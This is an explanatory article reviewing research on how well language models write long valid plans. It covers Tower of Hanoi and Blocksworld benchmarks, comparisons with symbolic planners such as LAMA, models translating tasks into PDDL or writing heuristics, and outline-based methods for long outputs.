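The two models at the top are the ones Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely, so Lawsen's point about shortened answers probably explains a good part of the original result. It explains very little of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which seldom mentioned length and still failed 78 per cent of the time at eight disks.

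Igbinedion and colleagues suspected that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the answer needs. To test this, they showed each model its finished solution and asked how many tokens it had taken to write. Estimates were about 24 per cent too high when the reasoning contained remarks about length, and 19 per cent too low when it didn't. But the models made these estimates after finishing their solutions, so the result can't show that a wrong estimate made them stop.

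For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in responses with remarks about length. Correct answers with such remarks were also 54 per cent longer than those without. Neither difference proves that the remarks reflect a cause of failure, since a model may be more likely to mention length when it is already having difficulty with the puzzle. The detector also flagged 21 per cent of the responses that human readers judged free of such remarks and missed 20 per cent of those they judged to contain them.

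Sometimes the remark was true. The required format spelled out each move in words, at about 25 tokens per move in Claude's tokenizer. Twelve disks would therefore need about 102,000 tokens, and both Claude models had a cap of 64,000. Igbinedion and colleagues nevertheless describe all their problems as within the models' limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't have solved any 12-disk puzzles under that cap, so its reported accuracy of 2 per cent is hard to explain. Several other scores don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 30, so the accuracy figures are best treated as approximate.

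In the most informative experiment, the researchers tried to remove the behaviour by training gpt-oss-20b on reasoning from correct solutions that didn't mention length. They trained it only on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. At seven disks, the rate of context anxiety fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent (from one problem in 30 to two). For this model at least, most of the attempts it no longer abandoned still ended in a wrong answer.

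### How do current models do?

Published Tower of Hanoi scores don't yet seem to cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models can output up to 128,000 tokens, enough to list the moves for 13 disks at 10 tokens per move if the reasoning leaves enough room. To solve that puzzle half the time, a model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 11,800 moves. GPT-5's results on the running-sum task already implied about one error in 9,800 steps in 2025. If choosing a move is about as easy as adding a number, solving 13 disks in a single response may now be possible.

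## Can a model now write a long valid plan without a planner?

A known procedure gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Most planning problems don't come with such a procedure, so the model has to find the right actions as well as write them down correctly. Until about 2024, language models were very bad at this, even when the plan was only a few steps long. In the most thorough recent test, the best model solved about two thirds of a set of hard competition problems in a single response, slightly more than a strong symbolic planner did. Its success depended heavily on the kind of problem.

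### The case that models can't plan

The classic test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand restacks blocks one at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for planning with language models, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 34 per cent of them after seeing one worked example. People did much better. GPT-4 solved only 14 per cent of problems in Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages, and about 12 per cent on average across all the domains.

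The researchers then replaced names such as "stack" and "unstack" with unrelated words or random strings. The problems were otherwise identical, and renaming makes no difference to a symbolic planner. GPT-4's score fell to 4 per cent with the unrelated words and 2 per cent with the random strings. According to *PlanBench*, this suggests that GPT-4 had been matching patterns instead of reasoning. GPT-4 also wasn't consistently better at problems with shorter solutions, so the length of the plan wasn't its main obstacle.

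Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Position* that language models cannot plan by themselves. By then, Claude 3 Opus could solve 59 per cent of the Blocksworld problems without an example, but none of the 600 scrambled ones. They argued that a model can't reason its way to a solution because it spends the same time on each token however hard the problem is. They also thought models couldn't check their own work. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to problems like map colouring, the results got worse because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them. They thought many claims that models could plan relied on examples like wedding plans, which look sensible because nobody checks whether each step is possible after the one before.

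The argument about fixed time per token is much weaker for reasoning models, which can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Progress was still slow at first. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary model solved 62.6 per cent of the unscrambled Blocksworld problems. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), the best of nine models averaged 63.4 per cent across several domains, and models did badly when a problem required coordinating resources.

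### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test in 2025 and added newer models in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks.

Each model had one attempt per task, in a single call with no tools. The prompt contained the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL, a plan validator, checked every plan. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

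| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360 | With scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | unaffected |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | unaffected |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and since each model had a single attempt, a second run might narrow or reverse that lead. With scrambled names, the two solved about the same number.

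These results undermine the old argument from scrambled names, at least for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 per cent fewer tasks when the names were scrambled. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer, so it still relied partly on what the words mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 Blocksworld tasks with scrambled names and only 21 with the usual ones. It generally used many more reasoning tokens on scrambled tasks, which may have helped.

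The names of relations can still matter in easy problems. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave a language model Blocksworld problems that need at most 12 steps. It solved 67.5 per cent of them when the relations had their normal names, such as "on" and "clear", and 40 per cent when the researchers replaced all these names. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed lines and illegal actions with the replacement names.

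Nobody seems to have published results on the 360 tasks for a model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, such as Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Which plans can models write?

The totals hide large differences between domains. The table compares GPT-5 with LAMA, which had almost the same total.

| Domain | The job | GPT-5 (of 45) | LAMA (of 45) | LAMA's longest plan (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
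| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 45 | 15 | 21 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 38 | 18 | 252 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 62 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 27 | 33 | 212 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places | 15 | 21 | 860 |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 21 | 28 | 1,194 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 35 | 45 | 1,438 |
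| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 14 | 34 | 1,194 |

GPT-5 did best in domains that a simple routine can solve. In Spanner, the agent can't walk back and each spanner works only once, so it should pick up every spanner it passes. LAMA has trouble with this domain because its estimate of the remaining work ignores that spanners get used up, and so treats one spanner as enough. GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, including those with hundreds of spanners.

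A simple routine doesn't guarantee success, though. Miconic also has one, which is to collect the passengers and drop each at the right floor, but GPT-5 failed ten of its 45 tasks while LAMA solved them all. The difficulty is probably keeping track of up to 470 passengers over a very long plan. Rovers requires both long plans and coordination, since up to 29 vehicles have to divide up the sampling, photography and data transmission. GPT-5 solved fewer than half as many of these tasks as LAMA.

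Transport is the closest match to the delivery plan. GPT-5 solved 60 per cent of the Transport tasks and LAMA solved 73 per cent. LAMA's longest Transport plan had 212 steps, so a 200-action plan would be among the longer ones, and GPT-5's chance of producing a valid one might be below 60 per cent.

Length alone no longer rules out a correct plan. Models have written several valid plans of more than 500 steps, including one of 1,729. By the compounding formula, a model that writes 1,729-step plans correctly half the time makes at most about one mistake per 2,500 steps. A single success at that length would be very unlikely at the error rates of a few years ago, but it doesn't prove that any model is that reliable.

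Reasoning models can still fail on puzzles with much shorter solutions. In *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026), models did worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution took more than 25 moves, and tools for reading, checking and solving PDDL problems helped only modestly. Monti and colleagues blame errors in counting and tracking positions, skills that a long PDDL plan with named objects may require less.

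### What goes into a single response

The models in this test could draft and correct a plan in their reasoning before giving it in one response. The results therefore show that a model can do without an outside planner or a series of separate calls, but not that it could write the 1,729 actions without working on them first.

The score also doesn't measure efficiency, so a valid plan counts even if a truck visits the same depot twice for no reason. LAMA's plans didn't have to be efficient either, since Corrêa and colleagues stopped it at the first plan it found.

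The language models need much more computing power than LAMA, which ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory. Running GPT-5 in the 2025 experiments cost about $100, or some 14 cents per task if that total covers both the normal and the scrambled versions. That expense would be negligible for a firm that needs one delivery plan a day, but not for one that replans every minute.

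A model's wrong answer is also harder to recognise than a planner's failure. When LAMA fails, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing. A model usually still returns a plan, and checking it reliably requires a validator. In slides for a planning workshop, Lipovetzky (2025) said that even reasoning models can't plan reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure on 115 of 360 tasks supports this, even though Scorpion Maidu failed on 126.

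Jendrik Seipp, who worked on the 360-task study, doesn't recommend replacing planners with models either. He writes in the abstract of his talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice", because having it build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper.

### Are the plans as short as possible?

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, the company's own model, finds the shortest plan. They designed Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan, so they didn't need a planner to find it.

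In these problems, the model has to build a new tower from certain goal blocks, most of which have other blocks on top. Removing a block that is in the way takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Every goal block except the bottom one then takes two more actions to pick up and stack. If $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

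$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

actions. One of the easiest problems has 50 blocks in six towers and asks for block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ actions.

They also rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with nodes and links instead of blocks and towers, so that the model couldn't rely on knowing Blocksworld. The table counts valid plans of any length.

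| Series | What grows | Problems | Gemini, blocks | Gemini, graph | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | Towers, their height and goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| High Towers | Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Harvest | Towers, each with one goal block | 43 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Towers, each with two goal blocks | 50 | 18 | not reported | 10 |

In the Grand Challenge and High Towers series, every valid plan Gemini wrote was the shortest possible, including one of 1,284 steps in the graph version. In the block version of Harvest, 9 of its 14 valid plans were optimal, and another had 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. In Interleaved Harvest, where the model can't deal with each tower separately, only 5 of its 18 valid plans were optimal. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for both Harvest series, but the detailed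 results above come to 33 and 36 per cent.

The comparison with planners is less impressive than it looks because LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, where it had 30 minutes, LAMA solved more Blocksworld tasks than GPT-5. The problems also suit a model that recognizes the routine for solving them. Except in Interleaved Harvest, each tower can be cleared independently, and a solver that knows this hardly has to search.

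In the earlier study, the largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan had 1,194 steps. Bohnet and colleagues also mistakenly describe the study as showing that models solved tasks of up to that size and wrote plans of that length.

Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of a problem's shortest plan, whether that plan was short or long. This suggests that it works through the plan step by step in its reasoning. The published summaries of that reasoning, which list the blocks to remove from each tower, suggest the same. At this rate, the delivery plan would need about 9,400 reasoning tokens before the first line of the answer. If each line of the answer takes another 10 tokens, a response would reach Gemini 3 Pro's cap of 65,536 tokens at around 1,150 steps. The cap may have caused some failures on the longest problems, where the model sometimes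 returned only a fragment of a plan, but many other failures occurred on problems with far fewer steps.

The constant error rate in the compounding formula can't easily explain the Grand Challenge results for the block version. Gemini solved all 15 of the shortest problems, which needed up to 422 steps, and failed all 16 of the longest, which needed 540 or more. With one error per 500 steps, it would have had about a 1 per cent chance of solving the whole first group and a 4 per cent chance of failing the whole second group. Any other constant rate would make one of these outcomes even less likely. The longer problems had more and taller towers, so each step was probably harder to get right. The graph version had no clear threshold, as Gemini failed a problem that needed 22 steps and solved the one that needed 1,284.

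### Two kinds of planning ability

A model may not need to fully master a problem to write a plan for it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems in 13 domains. The questions come from Kokel et al. (2026), *ACPBench Hard*, and include which actions are currently possible, what state follows an action, and which facts can ever become true. The researchers had the models answer directly, reason first, or work as agents that keep notes in files.

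They then asked whether one general planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model that fitted best gives each language model two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and each question two difficulties, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a language model can't make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other. The two-ability formula correctly predicted 86.1 per cent of the answers left out of the fitting, compared with 84.7 per cent for a single ability. The gain is small, but standard measures that penalise extra complexity also favoured two abilities.

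The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call *operational reasoning*, is working out whether an action is legal and what it changes. It improved with larger models and with reasoning. The second, *structural enumeration*, is working out everything that could be reached from a given state, or what every successful plan must pass through. It hardly improved.

| Question for Qwen3.5-27B | With reasoning | With a complete list of reachable states added |
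|---|---|---|
| Is this plan valid, and where does it fail? | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| What state follows this action? | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Which facts can ever become true? | 56.9% | 70.0% |
| What must every plan pass through? | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Which actions can ever become possible? | 6.9% | 10.0% |

The researchers conclude that the model can use a list of reachable states but can't produce one. The evidence is good on the question about facts, where the list raised accuracy by 13 points, but weak on the other two, which mainly test enumeration. When the researchers asked the model to write a program to produce the list, accuracy on the question about facts fell to 35.4 per cent, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly. Whenever a program produced a correct list, the final answer was also correct.

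This division could explain why models write long valid plans in some domains and fail in others. A model that has learned the routine for Spanner only has to check that its next action is legal, not consider every other action it could take. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't come out, so the solver has to work out which positions are still reachable. This would also explain how models can write long valid plans even though Kokel et al. found that they can't reliably identify the possible actions in a state, since a plan needs only one legal action at a time. But Huang and colleagues didn't ask for whole plans, and their largest model is probably far smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it isn't clear whether the models that solve the most tasks have the same weakness.

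## What is gained by handing the plan to a symbolic planner?

A symbolic planner won't return an illegal action, because it only considers actions that the rules allow. But someone has to write the rules and the facts in a formal language, and the planner will follow them even if they are wrong. Much of the recent research is about getting language models to write these rules and facts.

### The delivery problem in PDDL

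A PDDL description consists of two files. The *domain file* contains the rules, which stay the same from day to day. The *problem file* lists the trucks, packages and depots, where everything starts, and where the packages have to go. The rule for loading a package could look like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - package ?t - truck ?d - depot)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?d) (at ?t ?d))
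  :effect       (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?d))))
```

The *parameters* are placeholders for a package, a truck and a depot. The *preconditions* must be true before the action, which here means that the package and the truck are both at the depot. The *effects* are the changes the action makes, which here are that the package is in the truck and no longer at the depot. The problem file contains facts such as `(at package17 depot5)` and `(at truck3 depot12)`, and goals such as `(at package17 depot9)`.

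The model first turns the firm's request into a problem file. The planner starts from the state in that file, tries actions whose preconditions hold, and computes the resulting states until it reaches one where every goal is true. It can't make the mistake at line 57, because loading package 17 onto truck 3 isn't an option until truck 3 has driven to depot 5. A validator then replays the plan to catch errors caused by bugs in the planner. If the planner rejects a file or finds no plan, a program passes the error message back to the model, which repairs the description and tries again.

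The length of the problem file the model has to write depends on the number of objects, not the number of steps in the plan. If trucks can drive between any two depots, the delivery problem needs 40 starting positions, 40 destinations and four truck positions, for a total of 84 facts, plus a list of the objects. The file would be the same length if the plan took 800 actions instead of 200. In a more extreme case, the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the usual encoding has fewer than 200 facts, while the solution has 32,767 moves.

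### A valid plan for the wrong problem

If the model leaves `(at ?t ?d)` out of the precondition for loading, trucks can load packages from any distance. The planner may well produce a plan that relies on this, because it saves driving, and the validator will approve the plan because it checks against the same rules. Similarly, if the firm's trucks hold 15 packages each and the description omits that limit, the planner may overload them and the validator will still approve the plan.

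Errors that make the problem unsolvable are much easier to notice than errors that make it simpler. If the problem file omits package 17's starting position, no truck can load it, so the planner finds no plan and somebody looks into it. But if a precondition or goal is missing, the planner can still return a plan, and the error may go unnoticed. When Liu and colleagues tested their translation method, LLM+P, most failures were of the first kind. In one domain, GPT-4 forgot to state which floor tiles were next to each other, so the robots couldn't move.

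Human experts make these mistakes too. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the training problems of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The file placed a robot on a tile and also listed that tile as clear, so a second robot could drive onto it.

### Who does what?

LLM+P gives the model the smallest role, which is to write the problem file with one solved example to imitate. Liu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on 20 problems in each of seven domains. On its own, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for at most 60 per cent of the problems in any domain. With a planner, the success rate was at least 85 per cent in five of the seven domains, but only 20 per cent in Termes, a construction domain, and zero in the floor-tile domain. Without the example, GPT-4 didn't produce a usable problem file in any domain.

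Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, thought this role was too small. In their scheme, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a whole plan and outside critics, such as a plan validator or a program that adds up the budget, check it. The errors they find go into the next prompt, and the loop ends when the plan passes all the strict critics. A single attempt by GPT-4 succeeded 34 per cent of the time in Blocksworld and 14 per cent in Logistics. With a validator and up to 15 rounds, success rose to 82 and 70 per cent. It reached only about 10 per cent when the Blocksworld names were scrambled, since critics can't supply a good plan if the model doesn't propose one.

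LLM-Modulo is useful because a plan can often be checked even when a planner can't produce one. Each critic has to check only one aspect of the plan, and nobody has to express the whole problem in a planner's language. In an early test on travel planning, critics for constraints such as the budget raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold, from only 0.7 per cent. But the model still has to write every step of the plan, possibly many times, so LLM-Modulo doesn't solve the problem of length. Kambhampati and colleagues also concede that if a planner can solve the problem, using it can be orders of magnitude more efficient.

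A third option is to have the model write code once for a whole class of problems. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), the model describes a strategy for the domain in words, then turns it into a Python program. The program takes any problem in the domain and prints a plan, without searching or calling the model again. *GenePlan* (2026) improves such programs over many generations to make their plans shorter. Its programs took an average of 0.49 seconds per problem and cost $1.82 per domain to create. If each plan written directly by GPT-5 costs about 14 cents, as in the 360-task test, a $1.82 program would pay for itself after 13 plans.

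A program that solves every test problem may still fail on the next one. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol write each program along with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For 12 of 13 standard domains, they obtained a program and a proof that it solves all of the infinitely many valid problems. The user has to define which problems are valid. In Spanner, for instance, a valid problem has at least as many spanners as nuts and a path that never loops back on itself. If a user's problem later falls outside the definition, the proof no longer applies.

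### Code that guides the search

Sokoban and many other domains have no simple strategy for a program to follow. For these, the model can instead write a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how many actions remain from a given state. The planner uses it to decide which states to explore first. Asking a language model to write the heuristic is fairly safe because the planner still applies the rules, so a bad heuristic can make the search slow or unsuccessful but can't produce an illegal plan.

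In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), models wrote 25 heuristics for each of eight competition domains, and a program kept whichever did best on training problems. The planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics and 243 with a standard heuristic. Even a much faster planner using the best traditional heuristic solved only 324. Some of the plans had up to 1,500 steps, and all the experiments cost about $7 in total. Results varied by domain, and in Floortile the planner solved four problems with DeepSeek-R1's heuristic and ten with the standard one. According to *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), models can also write heuristics that work across domains and beat the best hand-made ones on competition problems.

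A planner can guarantee the shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining work. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics with this property and prove it in Lean. Their heuristic for Miconic, the domain with the lift, is

$$h = 2W + R + F$$

where $W$ is the number of passengers waiting, $R$ is the number in the lift, and $F$ is the number of floors it still has to visit, leaving out the one it is on. Each waiting passenger has to get in and out, which takes two actions. Each passenger in the lift only has to get out, and each floor needs at least one move. If the lift is on the ground floor and three people on floor 2 want to go to floor 5, then $h = 6 + 0 + 2 = 8$, which is exactly the length of the shortest plan.

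Writing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, the resulting planner found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the best existing planner of this type. Most of the lead came from the Spanner domain, where it solved 72 problems and Scorpion solved 30.

### Can models write the rules as well?

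LLM+P needs a human to write the domain file. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has a model write both the domain and problem files from a plain description that names the actions but doesn't give their preconditions or effects. The model acts as an agent, choosing when to edit a file, check its syntax or run a planner. It can also call a second model to review the plan. The second model is given the original description but not the PDDL, so its review isn't based on the first model's interpretation of the problem.

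Laule and colleagues tested this on 106 problems from four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. They ran each finished plan in a simulator the agent could not access, so a valid plan for a wrong description counted as a failure. All the methods in the table used the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Method | Problems solved | Plan failed in the simulator | No plan | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
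| PDDLCoder | 95 | 9 | 2 | 32,800 |
| Model plans directly | 79 | 27 | – | 7,400 |
| Model plans directly and checks itself | 74 | 32 | – | 22,800 |
| NL2Plan (earlier translator) | 48 | 19 | 39 | 44,000 |
| VML_PDDL (earlier translator) | 37 | 13 | 56 | 123,100 |

Both earlier translators did worse than asking the model for a plan directly. They often produced files with syntax errors, which the planner could not use. Handing a problem to a planner therefore helps only if the translation is good enough.

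Most of PDDLCoder's lead over direct planning came from one domain, Satellite, where it solved 34 of 36 problems and direct planning solved 20. In Ring and Peg, which Laule and colleagues designed themselves, direct planning did slightly better. The difference was clearer on large problems. Direct planning solved none with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest. Each method had only one run, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap by planning better on its own.

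Removing the reviewer cut the number of problems solved from 95 to 73 and raised the number of plans that failed in the simulator from 9 to 28. In Ring and Peg, success fell from 93 to 40 per cent. The model often omitted the rule that a ring can't move while another is on top of it, so the planner moved rings from underneath others. Neither a syntax check nor a planner can catch this kind of error.

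A weak model may not write files that the planner can use. Llama 4 Scout produced files with syntax errors for 99 of the 106 problems and solved none, and gpt-oss-120b solved 56. A final model call rewrote each plan in the simulator's format, so the model's work again grew with the length of the plan. When Laule and colleagues gave this step plans known to be correct, about 2 per cent failed after the rewriting. With a fixed domain file, an ordinary program could do this rewriting.

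*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the rules. Its system, LLM-DMGR, extracts relations such as "robot at room" from a description and looks up the words in dictionaries of meaning. A language model then writes one action at a time, and a program and a second model check each action for errors. Once the rules are complete, planners try them on one sample problem. If none finds a plan, two agents debate what to change and a third summarises their suggestions for the next attempt.

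Averaged over ten competition domains, planners found plans for 95 per cent of the test problems using rules that DeepSeek v4 Flash wrote with LLM-DMGR, and 93 per cent using rules from GPT-5 mini. When the models wrote the rules in a single pass, the figures were 53 and 71 per cent. Just asking the models to reason step by step achieved much of the gain with less computation, reaching 86 and 84 per cent. LLM-DMGR's clearest advantage was in Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with the most complicated rules of the ten, where it reached 47 and 33 per cent and every other method scored zero. It used two to three times as many tokens as a single pass.

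These scores come from a less demanding test than PDDLCoder's, because a problem counts as solved when a planner finds a plan under the *generated* rules, and nobody ran the plans under the original ones. Leaving out a precondition can therefore raise the score. Liu, Kong and colleagues also compared the two sets of rules. The generated rules contained about 98 per cent of the true preconditions and 97 per cent of the true effects, but the comparison didn't count false rules that the model had added. In the Movie domain, planners found a plan for every problem even though 15 per cent of the true effects were missing.

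### When the plan isn't the problem

A formal plan is of limited use if the agent can't carry out its steps. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The model first wrote a list of subgoals, either in ordinary English or in PDDL, and then tried to achieve each by clicking and typing.

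| | Human plan | English plan | PDDL plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals per task | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Clicks and other actions per task | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Human steps with an exact counterpart | – | 61% | 68% |
| Model's steps that match no human step | – | 29% | 15% |

The PDDL plans were shorter and closer to the human ones, and the agent completed more of their subgoals. But even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano finished only 36 per cent of the tasks, so most failures happened during execution. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open a web address directly, the page didn't exist a third of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, finishing 29 and 17 per cent of the tasks. All three are small models from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably click more reliably.

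Letting the agent revise its plan once, after it had seen the website, raised its success rate substantially. The revised plans were less like the human ones than the originals. This suggests the first plans failed partly because the model had to guess how each site worked. A symbolic planner would have the same difficulty, since nobody can write the preconditions for clicking a button on a page they haven't seen.

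### The limits of formalising and searching

Websites are not the only kind of task that is hard to formalise. A dispatcher may know that one driver hates the coast road, or that a customer will forgive one late delivery but not two in a row, and this knowledge is awkward to write as preconditions. Even distances can be a problem. The two systems with Lean proofs accept only a restricted form of PDDL in which every action counts the same, so their "shortest" delivery plan would have the fewest actions, but not necessarily the fewest kilometres. Full PDDL can include distances. In a household test by Liu and colleagues, the planner's robot picked up an empty soup can on its way to the pantry, for a total cost of 22, while GPT-4's own plan made a separate trip, for a total of 31.

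Tasks that don't suit PDDL can sometimes still use a planner's search. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), ordinary Rust code describes the possible actions and the goal, and a language model writes the heuristic. In many domains, the results matched those of the best planners for numeric problems. Somebody still has to write the code that describes the task, and that code can contain the same silent errors.

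The search can also become too large. In the delivery problem, each of the 40 packages can be at any of 12 depots or in any of four trucks, and each truck can be at any depot. That makes $16^{40} \times 12^4$ combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{52}$. A good heuristic lets the planner ignore almost all of them, but it still might not find a plan in time. Requiring the shortest plan makes the search much harder. In Barman, LLM+P found the shortest plan for only 20 per cent of the problems within 200 seconds, but it solved all of them when any valid plan was accepted.

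### Which tasks justify the trouble?

The best model in the test by Corrêa and colleagues solved slightly more problems than a strong planner, so needing a valid plan is no longer enough of a reason to formalise a task. For a one-off plan of ten steps, it is easier to ask a model and read the answer. A formal description is worth writing when the rules are few and stable, and when the plan is long, runs without anyone reading it first, or has to be provably the shortest. It is also worth more when the same kind of problem recurs, because the rules only have to be written and checked once.

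The delivery firm meets most of these conditions. It has three actions, a new problem every day, and perhaps software that carries out the plan automatically. It would want a validator anyway, and a PDDL validator needs the same two files as a planner. Once a person has checked the domain file, running a planner takes almost no further effort, so the firm can try one first and use a language model only when the search runs out of time. On the 360 competition tasks, GPT-5 and LAMA each solved about 205. Using whichever did better in each domain would have solved 254.

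## How do outlines, managed rounds and recursive calls produce long outputs?

A symbolic planner can't write a report on last year's deliveries, because nobody can state the rules for a good report in PDDL. For documents like this, the usual alternative to a single response is to have a language model divide up the work. It can write an outline and fill it in, direct a series of fresh calls through written notes, or write code that calls the model on pieces of the input. The methods differ in what each call passes to the next, and this largely determines which contradictions anyone can catch.

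### Outline, then expand

AgentWrite, the method Bai and colleagues used in 2024 to produce long training examples, starts with a call that breaks the writing task into paragraphs and gives each one a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. The model then writes the paragraphs in order, with one call for each. Each of these calls includes the original request, the whole outline, all the text written so far and the outline's entry for the next paragraph.

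Writing one paragraph per call, with all the earlier text in the context, only partly decomposes the task. Each call writes a short piece, so the output cap no longer limits the document's length, but each call must read more text than the one before. If a text has 20 paragraphs of 1,000 words, the last call reads 19,000 words of earlier text, and the 20 calls together read 190,000.

AgentWrite raised the length of GPT-4o's longest texts from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Bai and colleagues compared it with direct writing on 120 requests that specified a length. A text scored 100 for length if it matched the requested length exactly, and zero if it was less than a third or more than four times that length. GPT-4o graded the quality of the texts and was told to ignore their length.

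| Method | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality | Length score, over 4,000 words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o directly | 65.5 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite | 77.3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, all paragraphs at once | 79.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 |

On the longest requests, GPT-4o usually wrote about a third of the requested length or less. AgentWrite fixed this and slightly improved quality. But on requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, where GPT-4o came much closer to the target on its own, AgentWrite lowered quality by about three points. Current models can write far more in one response, so an outline probably starts to help only at greater lengths than in 2024.

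In the last row of the table, separate calls wrote all the paragraphs at the same time, without access to each other's text. Quality fell, and coherence fell most. A call that can read the earlier text can at least avoid contradicting it. In the delivery plan, the call that writes truck 2's actions could read in truck 1's lines that package 8 is waiting at the central depot.

AgentWrite has no step to check for contradictions. A later call can't change an earlier paragraph, and no call reads the finished document. Bai and colleagues noticed that some paragraphs repeated or summarised earlier ones.

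### An outline or a final check?

Outlines can also help when length isn't the main difficulty. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck using information from the web. Its system divides a request into at most six subtasks and works through them in order, using tools for searching, running code and editing files. Each subtask passes on its answer and any files it produced, but not the record of the steps it took.

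After the system combines the results, another call checks the combined output against the original request, the subtasks' answers and the files. If it finds a fault, a repair stage fixes only the faulty part. Zheng and colleagues switched the outline and the final check on and off separately, using the model GLM-5.2 in every run.

| Version | Score (out of 1) | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks that scored zero |
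|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 9 |
| Outline only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 2 |
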